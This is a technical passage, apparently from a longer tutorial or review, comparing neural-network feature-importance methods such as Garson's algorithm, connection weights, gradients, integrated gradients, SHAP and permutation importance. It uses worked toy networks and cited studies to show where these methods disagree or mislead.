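Suppose a first-layer ReLU unit computes how many degrees the day's temperature is below 16 °C. Half the days are warmer than 16 °C, a quarter are between 6 and 16 °C, and a quarter are colder than 6 °C. Two second-layer units take this shortfall as input. A "deep cold" unit is on when the shortfall exceeds 10 degrees, and a "mild" unit is on when it is below 10 degrees, including on warm days, when the shortfall is zero.

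| Path from the shortfall unit | Shortfall unit on | Second unit on | Product of the two shares | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to the deep cold unit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| to the mild unit | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Temperature reaches the output through each path on a quarter of the days, but multiplying the separate shares makes the second path look three times as important as the first.

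*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) expresses the output of a ReLU network exactly as a sum over paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights times the value of its input if all the units along it are on, and nothing otherwise. (Paths that start at a bias have the bias in place of the first weight and a constant 1 in place of the input.) Computing an exact average gradient therefore requires knowing, for each path, how often all its units are on together.

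The number of paths grows quickly with depth. A network with ten hidden layers of 64 units has about $10^{18}$ paths from each input. Standard software avoids listing them by working backwards through the network to compute the gradient on each example, and averaging these gradients accounts for every correlation. This calculation, which is the starting point of gradient-based importance scores, uses the data directly and doesn't need a separate weight product.

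### What weights alone can prove

The weights do set an upper limit on the gradient. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, multiply absolute weights through all the layers, a calculation they base on Garson's algorithm. For an input, the result is the sum of its absolute path products:

$$B_i = \sum_{\text{paths } p \text{ from } i}\ \prod_{\text{weights } w \text{ on } p} |w|.$$

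Their Lemma 3 shows that a sum of this kind limits how strongly the output can respond to a hidden unit, provided the slope of the activation function never exceeds 1 in size. ReLU and the sigmoid both meet this condition. The same proof works for inputs:

1. The chain rule writes the gradient as a sum over paths, where each term is the product of the weights and slopes along the path.
2. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms.
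3. No slope is larger than 1 in size, so deleting the slopes can only make a term larger or leave it unchanged.

ReLU has no slope at exactly zero, so Tsang and colleagues replace it with a series of smooth functions that approach it and whose slopes never exceed 1. This gives $|\partial y/\partial x_i| \le B_i$ on every possible example. Moving $x_i$ by $\delta$ therefore changes the prediction by at most $B_i\,\delta$.

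In the gas network, a thermometer's limit is 0.25 cubic metres per degree, and the gradient reaches it on every cold day. In the house with air conditioning, the limit is 0.5, but the gradient never exceeds 0.25 because the heating and cooling units are never on together.

If $B_i$ is zero, every path from the input contains a zero weight, and the input cannot affect the prediction on any data. Tsang and colleagues note that the weights of a trained network are generally not zero, so $B_i$ is rarely exactly zero. They train with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. A small limit is nearly as useful as a zero. In the version of the gas network with an output weight of 0.0004, going from zero to four people cannot change the daily prediction by more than 0.0016 cubic metres, so we can call the number of people negligible for that network without seeing any data.

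The signed sum doesn't allow that conclusion. An input that feeds only a unit that is always off has no effect, whatever its score. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), which applies Garson's and Olden's methods to forecasts of radon in an underground laboratory, is therefore incorrect in general when it states that inputs with low relevance produce Olden scores close to zero. A score of zero also doesn't show that an input is irrelevant, as the air-conditioned house demonstrates.

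$B_i$ is an upper limit on an input's effect, so we can't infer an input's rank from a large $B_i$. Tsang and colleagues say their limit indicates how important a variable "can be". Suppose one input has a limit of 100 and another a limit of 1. The first may feed only units that never switch on, while the second changes every prediction. To prove that the first input ranks above the second, we would need a lower limit on the first's effect that exceeds the second's upper limit, and weights alone don't provide one.

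Biases and a known range of inputs can sometimes establish which ReLU units are on. If no day in the data is warmer than 15 °C, the bias of 16 keeps the heating unit on, and the gradient for each thermometer is exactly −0.25. More generally, wherever all the ReLU units are on, the network is linear and the signed products are its exact coefficients.

In deep networks, the upper limits can become too large to be useful. A network's path-norm is the sum of the absolute values of all its path products. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) used the path-norm to bound how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. For ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, the bound was about 30 orders of magnitude too large. This bound does not apply to the gradient, but its other factors are fairly small, so most of the excess probably comes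 from the path-norm.

### Changes that leave the predictions alone

A score that measures how inputs affect the predictions should stay the same when the weights change but the predictions don't. Several kinds of weight change leave the predictions the same, and each of the scores changes under at least one of them.

The best known is the rescaling of a ReLU unit, which we discussed with Garson's algorithm. It works for any positive factor $\lambda$, because $\max(0, \lambda z) = \lambda \max(0, z)$. Theorists of ReLU networks value path products because rescaling leaves them unchanged. *Path-conditioned training* (2026), for example, uses them to separate what a network computes from the arbitrary scale of its weights.

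Rescaling does change the output-weighted Garson scores. By choosing $\lambda$ for each hidden unit, we can give almost all the influence to any one of them. If the three-input network that Ibrahim published in 2013 had ReLU hidden units, rescaling could move the score of $x_1$ to any value between 2.0% and 33.5%, its lowest and highest shares within a single unit. Near the upper end, $x_1$ would overtake $x_3$, which ranks second with the published weights.

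Rescaling does not change the scores from the cancelling form of Garson's algorithm, but splitting a hidden unit can. Replacing a unit with two copies that each have half its output weight leaves the predictions the same for any activation function, but the cancelling form then counts the unit twice. Splitting the gas network's hot water unit this way raises the score for the number of people from 50% to 66.7% and lowers each thermometer's score from 25% to 16.7%.

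The connection weights method still works after both changes, but it fails when a network uses an identity that Tsang and colleagues mention, $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$. The two ReLU units on the left together pass on the same value as a single unit that is always on. One is on when $z$ is positive and the other when it is negative, so the gradient includes only one of them at a time. The signed sum includes both, so it is twice as large. Suppose a network computes $x_1 + 1.5\,x_2$, using such a pair for $x_1$ and one always-on unit for $x_2$. The method gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of 1.5, so it ranks $x_1$ first even though $x_2$ has the larger effect.

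We can take this further and add any number $k$ to a thermometer's score. Give the gas network three more hidden units and a larger output bias, which together contribute

$$k\max(0, x_1) - k\max(0, -x_1) - k\max(0, x_1 + 100) + 100k.$$

These terms add up to zero at every temperature above −100 °C, so the predictions there don't change. But the signed sum for $x_1$ increases by $k + k - k = k$, because the score depends on the slopes at the extremes and the new units do affect the prediction below −100 °C.

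Training is unlikely to produce units that cancel so neatly. Tsang and colleagues make the same point about their own identity, noting that random fluctuations keep trained weights from being exactly equal. But the construction still shows that two networks can make the same predictions on realistic data without having similar scores.

| Change that preserves the predictions | Connection weights | Sum of absolute products | Garson, cancelling | Garson, output-weighted |
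|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale a ReLU unit | same | same | same | changes |
| Split a unit into two copies | same | same | changes | same |
| Replace an always-on ReLU unit with an opposite pair | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Measure an input in other units | changes | changes | changes | changes |

The last row matters most in everyday work. Converting only the second thermometer to Fahrenheit divides its weight by 1.8, so the cancelling form gives 32.1% to the Celsius thermometer and 17.9% to the Fahrenheit one, although both measure the same air.

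The usual remedy is to standardise the inputs by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The corresponding weights are then $\sigma_i$ times as large, so the signed sum becomes

$$C_i^{\text{std}} = \sigma_i\,C_i.$$

Suppose the temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C and the number of people a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying each score by its input's standard deviation changes the gas network's scores from −0.25, −0.25 and 0.4 to −1.25, −1.25 and 0.4, which moves the thermometers from last place to first. The standard deviations come from the data, so even a ranking "from weights alone" is meaningful only if someone has already used the data to choose the scale. Multiplying by the full range instead of the standard deviation raises the relative score of an input that is usually steady but occasionally takes an extreme value.

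### A correct coefficient for an unrelated input

The weight product can mislead us about the world even without these problems, when the model is linear, the inputs are standardised, and the product equals the coefficient.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two sensors that record brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest $s$ together with a strong disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

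$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad s = x_1 - x_2.$$

The best model gives the two sensors weights of 1 and −1, which are equal in magnitude, even though the second sensor contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who took such weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

With a gas meter, today's consumption is today's reading minus yesterday's, so the weights are again 1 and −1. Yesterday's reading depends mostly on how long the meter has been installed, so you can learn almost nothing from it alone about how much gas the house burned today.

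The unrelated input can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the task is to tell two kinds of brain activity apart. The first sensor's correlation with the correct answer is 0.83, and the second's is only 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first.

Statisticians call an input like the second sensor a suppressor variable. It improves the predictions by removing noise from another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, calculate how much weight it needs. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standard deviations of the noise in the two inputs, and let $c$ be the correlation between the two noises. The best linear model then has

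$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

If the noises are uncorrelated, the second input gets no weight. If they are correlated, its weight grows without limit as its noise shrinks relative to the first input's.

If we change $x_2$ alone, the prediction changes by exactly as much as the coefficient indicates. The model would also be less accurate without the second sensor, because it could no longer remove the heartbeat. But we cannot infer from either fact that $x_2$ is related to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) therefore distinguishes an input's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the target.

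For linear models, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues have a remedy. They replace each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output:

$$a_i = \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \hat y).$$

If the signal and the disturbance are independent, the first sensor gets the variance of the signal and the second gets zero. The remedy needs the data, because the covariance depends on how the inputs vary together. The weights alone are enough only if the inputs are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues point out is hardly ever true of brain recordings.

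Switching from weights to another common importance score may not help. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), the covariance score gives the suppressor no importance, but permutation importance can. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues list gradients and several other popular methods that can do the same. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts from the same two-sensor example and addresses the problem for non-linear models.

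Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is for. *Feature salience* (2026) considers image classifiers that use a watermark only to cancel unwanted variation. In that case, a high score for the watermark would not mean that the model has learned a shortcut, and correcting the model for one could make it less accurate. The ranking should include the suppressor when it is used to understand how the model works, but not when a scientist is using it to find out what is related to a disease.

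The covariance remedy assesses inputs one at a time, so it misses inputs that matter only in combination, a limitation that Martin and Haufe (2026) discuss in *cc-Shapley*. For example, suppose two coins are tossed and the target is 1 if they land on different sides and 0 otherwise. The two coins together determine the target, but neither coin alone helps predict it, so a perfect model's output has zero covariance with each of them.

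Taking the other inputs into account, however, brings the suppressor back. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified model, the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. After a breakfast with $C = 20$, the expected reading is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so a reading of 130 points to diabetes. After a breakfast with $C = 100$, the expected readings are 125 and 165, and the same 130 looks healthy. A good model must therefore lower its estimate of the risk as carbohydrate goes up. Anyone who reads the negative score as a fact about health would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

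Martin and Haufe propose measuring what one could learn about diabetes from carbohydrate if someone had set the glucose level instead of observing it. By this definition, carbohydrate has no importance. But the calculation requires knowing that breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose and not the other way round, which in general can't be determined from the weights or the data.

The same doubt applies to Kiran and colleagues' white-bread scores, even when they are not read as causal. Their networks take in many measures of diet, sleep and mood, which probably share much of their noise because people who report one habit carelessly may report others carelessly too. White bread could get a score of −1.28 for sleeplessness because it helps to correct another answer in the questionnaire, even if people who eat more of it sleep no better or worse than others.

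## Scores that use data, compared on one small network

Running the network on examples captures information that weight products leave out. Many methods turn the results into one score per input. Some summarise the gradient, some divide a single prediction among the inputs, and some remove an input and measure what changes.

### Summaries of the gradient

Besides the average gradient $M_i$, the software of Pizarroso and colleagues reports the gradient's standard deviation $S_i$ and its root mean square $Q_i$ over the dataset. For $N$ examples,

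$$Q_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\big(x^{(n)}\big)\right)^2}.$$

The three satisfy $Q_i^2 = M_i^2 + S_i^2$, so the root-mean-square gradient is large whenever the gradient is large on average or varies a lot.

Pizarroso and colleagues tried the three summaries on simulated data in which the target was $x_1^2 - 0.5\,x_2$ plus a little noise, and a third input played no role. The gradient of $x_1^2$ is $2x_1$, which is positive for half the examples and negative for the other half, so the trained network's mean gradient for $x_1$ was about 0. Its standard deviation was about 2. For the third input, both the mean and the standard deviation were close to 0. The mean alone therefore doesn't distinguish the strongest input from the one that played no role.

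They found the same pattern in real data on daily electricity demand in Madrid. Warmer weather lowers demand in winter and raises it in summer, as in our house with gas-fired air conditioning.

*Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (Horel, Mison and colleagues, 2018) uses the root-mean-square gradient as its global score, because squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. The score is also fast to compute. For a network that predicts credit card defaults, it took half a second on 25,000 customers, while LIME, which fits a separate linear model around each prediction, took six hours.

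Steepness is not the same as the distance an input moves the prediction over its range, though. Horel and colleagues tested their score on the target

$$\cos(x_1) + \sin(x_2) + 2x_3 + x_4 + 0.01\,x_5,$$

with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The cosine and sine terms got similar scores, which they consider intuitive. For a perfectly trained network, the two root-mean-square gradients would be 0.66 and 0.75. But the sine term has more than twice the variance of the cosine term, 0.43 against 0.20. Rapid ripples widen the gap. A term like $0.1\sin(100x)$ has a root-mean-square gradient of about 7, well above the 2 of the term $2x_3$, but it can never move the prediction by more than 0.2.

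### Dividing one prediction among the inputs

Gradient × input, a per-example score, multiplies the gradient by the value of the input:

$$G_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

In the gas network on the 6 °C day, this gives −1.5 for each thermometer and 1.2 for the people, the same as the per-example version of the connection weights method. On the 20 °C day, it gives 0 for each thermometer and 1.2 for the people, whereas the weights-only version gave the thermometers a combined −10.

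Koenen and Wright derive the formula by taking the straight line that touches the function at the example and following it to the point where every input is zero. The score therefore compares the day with a reference day, or baseline, when it is 0 °C and nobody is home, which is not a neutral choice.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, makes the baseline $x'$ explicit:

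$$I_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients scores each input by averaging its gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the example, then multiplying that average by the input's change between the two. The scores of all inputs add up exactly to the difference between the network's predictions for the example and the baseline, a property called completeness.

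In this example, the input is the 20 °C day and the baseline is the 6 °C day, with three people at home on both. The gradient for each thermometer is −0.25 for the first ten degrees and zero for the last four, so each gets a score of −2.5. Together, the two scores account for the whole drop from 6.4 to 1.4 cubic metres. Gradient × input scores both thermometers zero on the 20 °C day. In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

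Layer-wise relevance propagation uses the activations. It starts with the prediction and passes it back layer by layer, so that each hidden unit or input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and weighted sum $z_j$, the unit or input $i$ below it, with activation or value $a_i$, receives

$$r_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

On the 6 °C day, the heating unit contributed 5 of the 6.4 cubic metres, so it gets a relevance of 5. Its weighted sum of 10 consists of −3 from each thermometer and 16 from the bias. Each thermometer receives $-\tfrac{3}{10}\cdot 5 = -1.5$, and the bias receives the remaining 8. The thermometers' scores match gradient × input, and Koenen and Wright note that the two methods always agree in networks that use only ReLU. Other rules for passing relevance back can give different results.

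Most studies of disagreement include SHAP, which switches the inputs from a baseline to their actual values one at a time and records how much the prediction changes at each step. It then averages these changes over every possible order, or a sample of orders, and usually over many baselines from the dataset.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that this averaging and integrated gradients can disagree. Their example is $y = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. If the inputs change one at a time, the minimum stays at zero until the second one changes, so that input gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders therefore gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer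 over the other.

To rank inputs with any of these per-example methods, we can average the sizes of the scores over the dataset.

### Removing an input

Shuffling, the removal test from the study of drug-carrying particles, measures how much the network's error grows when one input's values go to random examples. If $L$ is the error measure, $t^{(n)}$ is the target for example $n$, and $\tilde{x}^{(n)}$ is the example with input $i$ shuffled, the score is

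$$P_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(t^{(n)}, y(\tilde{x}^{(n)})\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(t^{(n)}, y(x^{(n)})\big).$$

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) show in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that when the network predicts perfectly and $L$ is the squared error, the expected score is the mean squared change in the prediction. If the input is also independent of the others, the expected score is twice the average variance that remains in the output when all the other inputs stay fixed.

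Instead of shuffling the input, we can set it to the same baseline value, such as zero or its mean, on every example.

| Score | Data it needs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or root-mean-square gradient | inputs of many examples | none |
| Gradient × input | one example | zero, implicitly |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (rule above) | one example and its activations | zero, implicitly |
| Integrated gradients | one example | the user's choice |
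| SHAP | one example and a set of baselines | usually many examples |
| Shuffling | inputs and targets of many examples | values from other examples |
| Fixing an input | inputs and targets of many examples | the fixed value |

### One network, scored every way

The following network has three inputs and four hidden units, and it is simple enough to give exact values for every score:

$$y = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1 - 100) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + 5).$$

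Let the inputs be independent and uniformly distributed between −3 and 3. The first unit switches on only when $x_1$ exceeds 10, so it is always off. The next two take turns and together compute $3|x_2|$. The last is always on. On these data, the network therefore computes

$$y = 3|x_2| + x_3 + 5.$$

Because $y$ is a sum of separate functions of independent inputs, its variance splits exactly into one part per input. The first input contributes nothing. Since $|x_2|$ is uniform between 0 and 3, its variance is 0.75, and $3|x_2|$ contributes $9 \cdot 0.75 = 6.75$. The third input contributes $6^2/12 = 3$. The right order on the movement question is therefore $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_1$. If the target is $y$ itself, the accuracy question gives the same order, because the best model without $x_2$ would have a mean squared error of 6.75 and the best model without $x_3$ an error of 3.

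| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribution to the output variance** | 0 | 6.75 | 3 |
| Connection weights | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute products | 100 | 6 | 1 |
| Garson, cancelling form | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Garson, output-weighted form | 58.8% | 35.3% | 5.9% |
| Mean gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square gradient | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient × input, mean size | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
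| Integrated gradients from zero, mean size | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Shuffling, squared error | 0 | 13.5 | 6 |
| Fixing at the mean, squared error | 0 | 27 | 3 |

The connection weights method ranks the inputs in exactly the reverse of the correct order. It counts the path from $x_1$ in full even though the unit on that path is always off, and it cancels the two paths from $x_2$ against each other even though their units are never on together. Standardising the inputs would not help, because all three have the same standard deviation.

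Taking absolute values solves the problem for $x_2$ but not for $x_1$. The cancelling form of Garson's algorithm puts $x_2$ first, but only because $x_2$ feeds two of the four hidden units, and it still ties the useless $x_1$ with $x_3$.

Using data doesn't guarantee the right answer either. The mean gradient gives $x_2$ a score of zero, the same as $x_1$, because the slopes for $x_2$, 3 and −3, cancel. The other data-based scores in the table get the order right but disagree about relative importance. Fixing $x_2$ at its mean makes it look nine times as important as $x_3$, while shuffling makes it look only 2.25 times as important. The mean of $x_2$ is zero, where $|x_2|$ is smallest, so fixing it there lowers almost every prediction.

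If all the weights stay the same but $x_1$ is drawn from between 8 and 14, the first unit is on for two-thirds of the examples. When it is on, it adds $100(x_1 - 10)$ to the output. Its contribution to the variance rises from 0 to about 17,800, more than 99.9% of the total. The root-mean-square gradient for $x_1$ rises from 0 to 82 and the shuffling score from 0 to about 35,600, while the scores of the other two inputs stay the same. The right order is now $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$.

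The sum of absolute products, which was wrong before, now ranks the inputs correctly. The connection weights method places $x_1$ correctly but still ranks $x_3$ above $x_2$, as does the mean gradient. No score computed from weights alone can rank the inputs correctly in both cases, because it must give the same order each time and the correct orders differ.

Gradient × input also has a weakness that shows up in the new data. At $x_1 = 11$, the first unit adds 100 to the prediction, but gradient × input gives $x_1$ a score of $11 \cdot 100 = 1{,}100$ because it leaves out the −1,000 that comes from the bias. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives exactly 100.

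### Examples that the dataset doesn't contain

A much smaller change in the data can reverse the ranking. Suppose $x_1$ stays between −3 and 3 except in one example out of a thousand, where it equals 11 and raises the output by 100. Then $x_1$ contributes about 10 to the output variance, which ranks it first. Its root-mean-square gradient is 3.16, slightly above the 3 for $x_2$.

A sample of 500 examples has a 61% chance of containing none of the rare ones. In such a sample, every data-based score in the table is exactly zero for $x_1$. The weights are still useful here, because an absolute product of 100 gives the user a reason to check whether $x_1$ ever goes above 10.

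A gradient can be zero for an input that affects the output, even when the data cover that input's whole range. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Averaging over many examples usually helps, but it fails when the rise is steep. Add a fourth input to the network, again uniform between −3 and 3, that works like a switch:

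$$10\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x_4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x_4 - 1)\big].$$

The term is 0 for negative values of $x_4$ and 10 for almost all positive ones. It contributes a variance of 25, so with $x_1$ back between −3 and 3, $x_4$ is the most important input. But the term's gradient is non-zero only in a window 0.001 wide, which contains one example in 6,000 on average. With 1,000 examples, there is an 85% chance that the gradient is zero on all of them and $x_4$ ties for last place. Otherwise, its root-mean-square gradient is at least 316, and $x_4$ ranks first by a wide margin. Shuffling gives $x_4$ a stable score of about 50.

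In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on hand-built networks like these. In one network, some inputs can cancel the effect of others, which pushes the gradients of the hidden layers to zero. Integrated gradients and gradient × input both had an error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a sampling version of SHAP. When they trained ordinary networks on the same task, integrated gradients was slightly ahead, at 0.060 to 0.068. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish completely.

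Gradient × input did much worse than integrated gradients on some of the other hand-built networks. In one, an input value of zero carries information, as a heart rate of zero would for a doctor. Gradient × input multiplies by that value, so it always gives the input a score of zero. Its error was 11.9, compared with 0.000 for integrated gradients. But Lee and colleagues calculated the right answers by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero, which favours methods that make the same comparison.

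Integrated gradients came last in their test on text. They trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger word, then measured how much of each method's score fell on that word. Removing parts of the prompt one at a time scored a perfect 1.000, the sampling version of SHAP 0.669, and integrated gradients 0.040. Integrated gradients probably did badly because the straight line between a blank and a word passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

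### The choice of baseline

In the worked network, changing the baseline can reverse the order of two inputs on the same example. When $x_2 = 2$ and $x_3 = 2.5$, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero for every input gives $x_2$ a score of 6 and $x_3$ a score of 2.5. With a baseline of −2 for every input, the scores are 0 and 4.5. The score for $x_2$ falls to 0 because the network treats $x_2 = -2$ and $x_2 = 2$ identically. Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure changes from different baselines.

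Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, conclude that methods disagree mainly because their baselines differ. They trained networks on simulated data in which they knew each input's contribution to each target. Integrated gradients with the mean as its baseline and several SHAP-like methods closely tracked those contributions. Plain gradients mostly had near-zero correlations with the contributions, as expected, because the gradient of a linear term is the same on every example while the term's contribution varies.

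Plain gradients did far better at separating ten inputs that affected the target from ten that didn't, and they were almost perfect for linear effects. A method can therefore be poor at explaining single predictions but good at finding which inputs matter overall. Gradient × input had trouble with non-linear effects in both tasks. However, Koenen and Wright's simulations had no correlated inputs or interactions, the conditions that cause the most trouble for removal tests.

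### Shuffling correlated inputs

Shuffling one input breaks its link with the others, so it creates impossible combinations like the mismatched thermometer readings. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that testing the importance of pregnancy this way in a model that also includes gender requires predictions about pregnant men.

Suppose that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal, and add a fifth hidden unit to the worked network that contributes $50\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3 - 4)$. The difference is always zero on real data, so the unit is always off and the predictions don't change. Shuffling $x_3$ turns the unit on in one example out of 18 and raises the score of $x_3$ from 6 to about 80. The connection weights score of $x_1$ has the same problem, because it counts a unit that is never on.

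Hooker and Mentch measured the effect with ten inputs and a linear target. The first five inputs had the same coefficient, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three in trained neural networks, and often above an input with a larger coefficient. It ranked all the inputs correctly in linear regressions, because a linear model continues in the same straight line outside the data.

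Borgonovo and colleagues repeated this test with a different standard of correctness. Hooker and Mentch held that the two correlated inputs should tie with the three others that have the same coefficient. Borgonovo and colleagues define an input's importance as what it adds beyond the other inputs, so the correct score of each correlated input falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. At 0.9, the correlated inputs would rank below every input except the one with no effect.

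Borgonovo and colleagues measure what an input adds by predicting it from the other inputs and shuffling only the part that the prediction misses. For a linear regression with interaction terms, fitted to a dataset of Boston house values, this reduced the score for the share of land zoned for large plots from about 220 to 0.72. For a neural network, the score for access to highways was about 300% higher with ordinary shuffling than with the restricted version, but the most important inputs were broadly the same. A similar problem arose with SHAP on the regression. Its explanation for the value of one $8,800 house used combinations of inputs for which the model predicted values as low as −$1 million.

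Restricted shuffling can underrate inputs that predict each other, such as the two thermometers. If every day is colder than 16 °C and the standard deviations are still 5 °C and one person, ordinary shuffling gives each thermometer a score of 3.1 and the number of people 0.32. Restricted shuffling gives each thermometer zero because the other one predicts it perfectly. The number of people then ranks first, even though the network needs at least one of the thermometers.

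### How often the methods disagree

Methods often disagree on single predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct until the methods share the same assumptions, such as what it means for an input to be absent and which baseline to use.

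High agreement can be just as hard to interpret. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.96 between integrated gradients and gradient × input in every model, but a correlation of −0.35 between integrated gradients and plain gradients in one of them. Gradient × input multiplies a gradient by the input's value, and integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the input's distance from a baseline. In our worked network, with inputs between −3 and 3 and a baseline of zero, the two methods give identical scores, so their agreement adds no evidence that either is right.

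A single method can give conflicting results when its settings change. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, used removal tests on networks that detect floods in satellite radar images. They varied only the size and shape of the patches they covered and the values they replaced them with, and some of the resulting maps contradicted each other. A replacement value can have a physical meaning in radar images, so a plain grey square is not a neutral way to delete something.

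The ranking of methods also changes with the task. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) compared 14 methods on logical problems with known answers. Shuffling had the best average rank, 3.50, on problems of the type "exactly one of these is true" (XOR), but its average rank fell to 8.94 on "at least one of these is true" (OR). The likely reason is that changing one of two inputs always changes the answer to XOR, but has no effect on OR if the other input is already true, so shuffling understates the importance of both inputs in OR. Integrated gradients had the best average rank over all the problems, but that rank was 5.24, so no method was consistently the best.

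Studies of medical data report similar differences between methods, but have no known correct ranking to check them against. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applied several methods to networks that detect depression from recordings of brain activity. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, agreed noticeably less with the other methods than those methods agreed with each other. Covering parts of the recording gave the most consistent rankings, but its rank-agreement score was only 0.428.

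Global rankings can agree much better. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) splits a model's output into effects of single inputs and of combinations. On five tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, its global rankings had mean rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 with those from three versions of SHAP. Averaging over a dataset removes much of the variation between single predictions. But this method and SHAP also divide up the output in related ways, so the correlations are weak evidence of how well SHAP would agree with gradients or weight products.

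Correlated inputs can make explanations differ even for very simple models. *GRANITE* (2026) gives an example in which two explanations of an input differ although it enters the model linearly, with no interactions. One explanation changes the input alone, and the other also accounts for what its value implies about the remaining inputs. For our pair of thermometers, the first is like warming one by hand, and the second is like learning from its reading that the day is warm.

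All these comparisons apply different methods to the same model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) instead uses SHAP throughout and changes the model. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, two models that made the same prediction had explanations with a rank correlation below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between decision-tree and linear models. In one example, both models rate a defendant as high-risk, but one relies most on prior convictions and the other on age.

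"The same prediction" here means the same yes-or-no answer, which two models can give even when their risk estimates are quite different. If their estimates matched for every possible person, SHAP would give both models identical scores, because it depends only on a model's outputs and the choice of baselines. The disagreement therefore comes from differences between the models that aren't visible in the yes-or-no answers.

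## Tests on simulated data where the right ranking is known

In a simulation, the researcher writes the formula that produces the target, so we know in advance how much each input matters and can check which scores are right. We can't learn this by comparing the scores with each other. Scientists who use the connection weights method still cite one such test, published in 2004, as their reason for trusting it.

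### The 2004 comparison

Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek (2003) reviewed eight ways of scoring a network's inputs using a real dataset, so nobody knew the true ranking. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) instead used random datasets in which they had set the relationship between the inputs and the target themselves, and measured how similar each method's ranking was to the true one.

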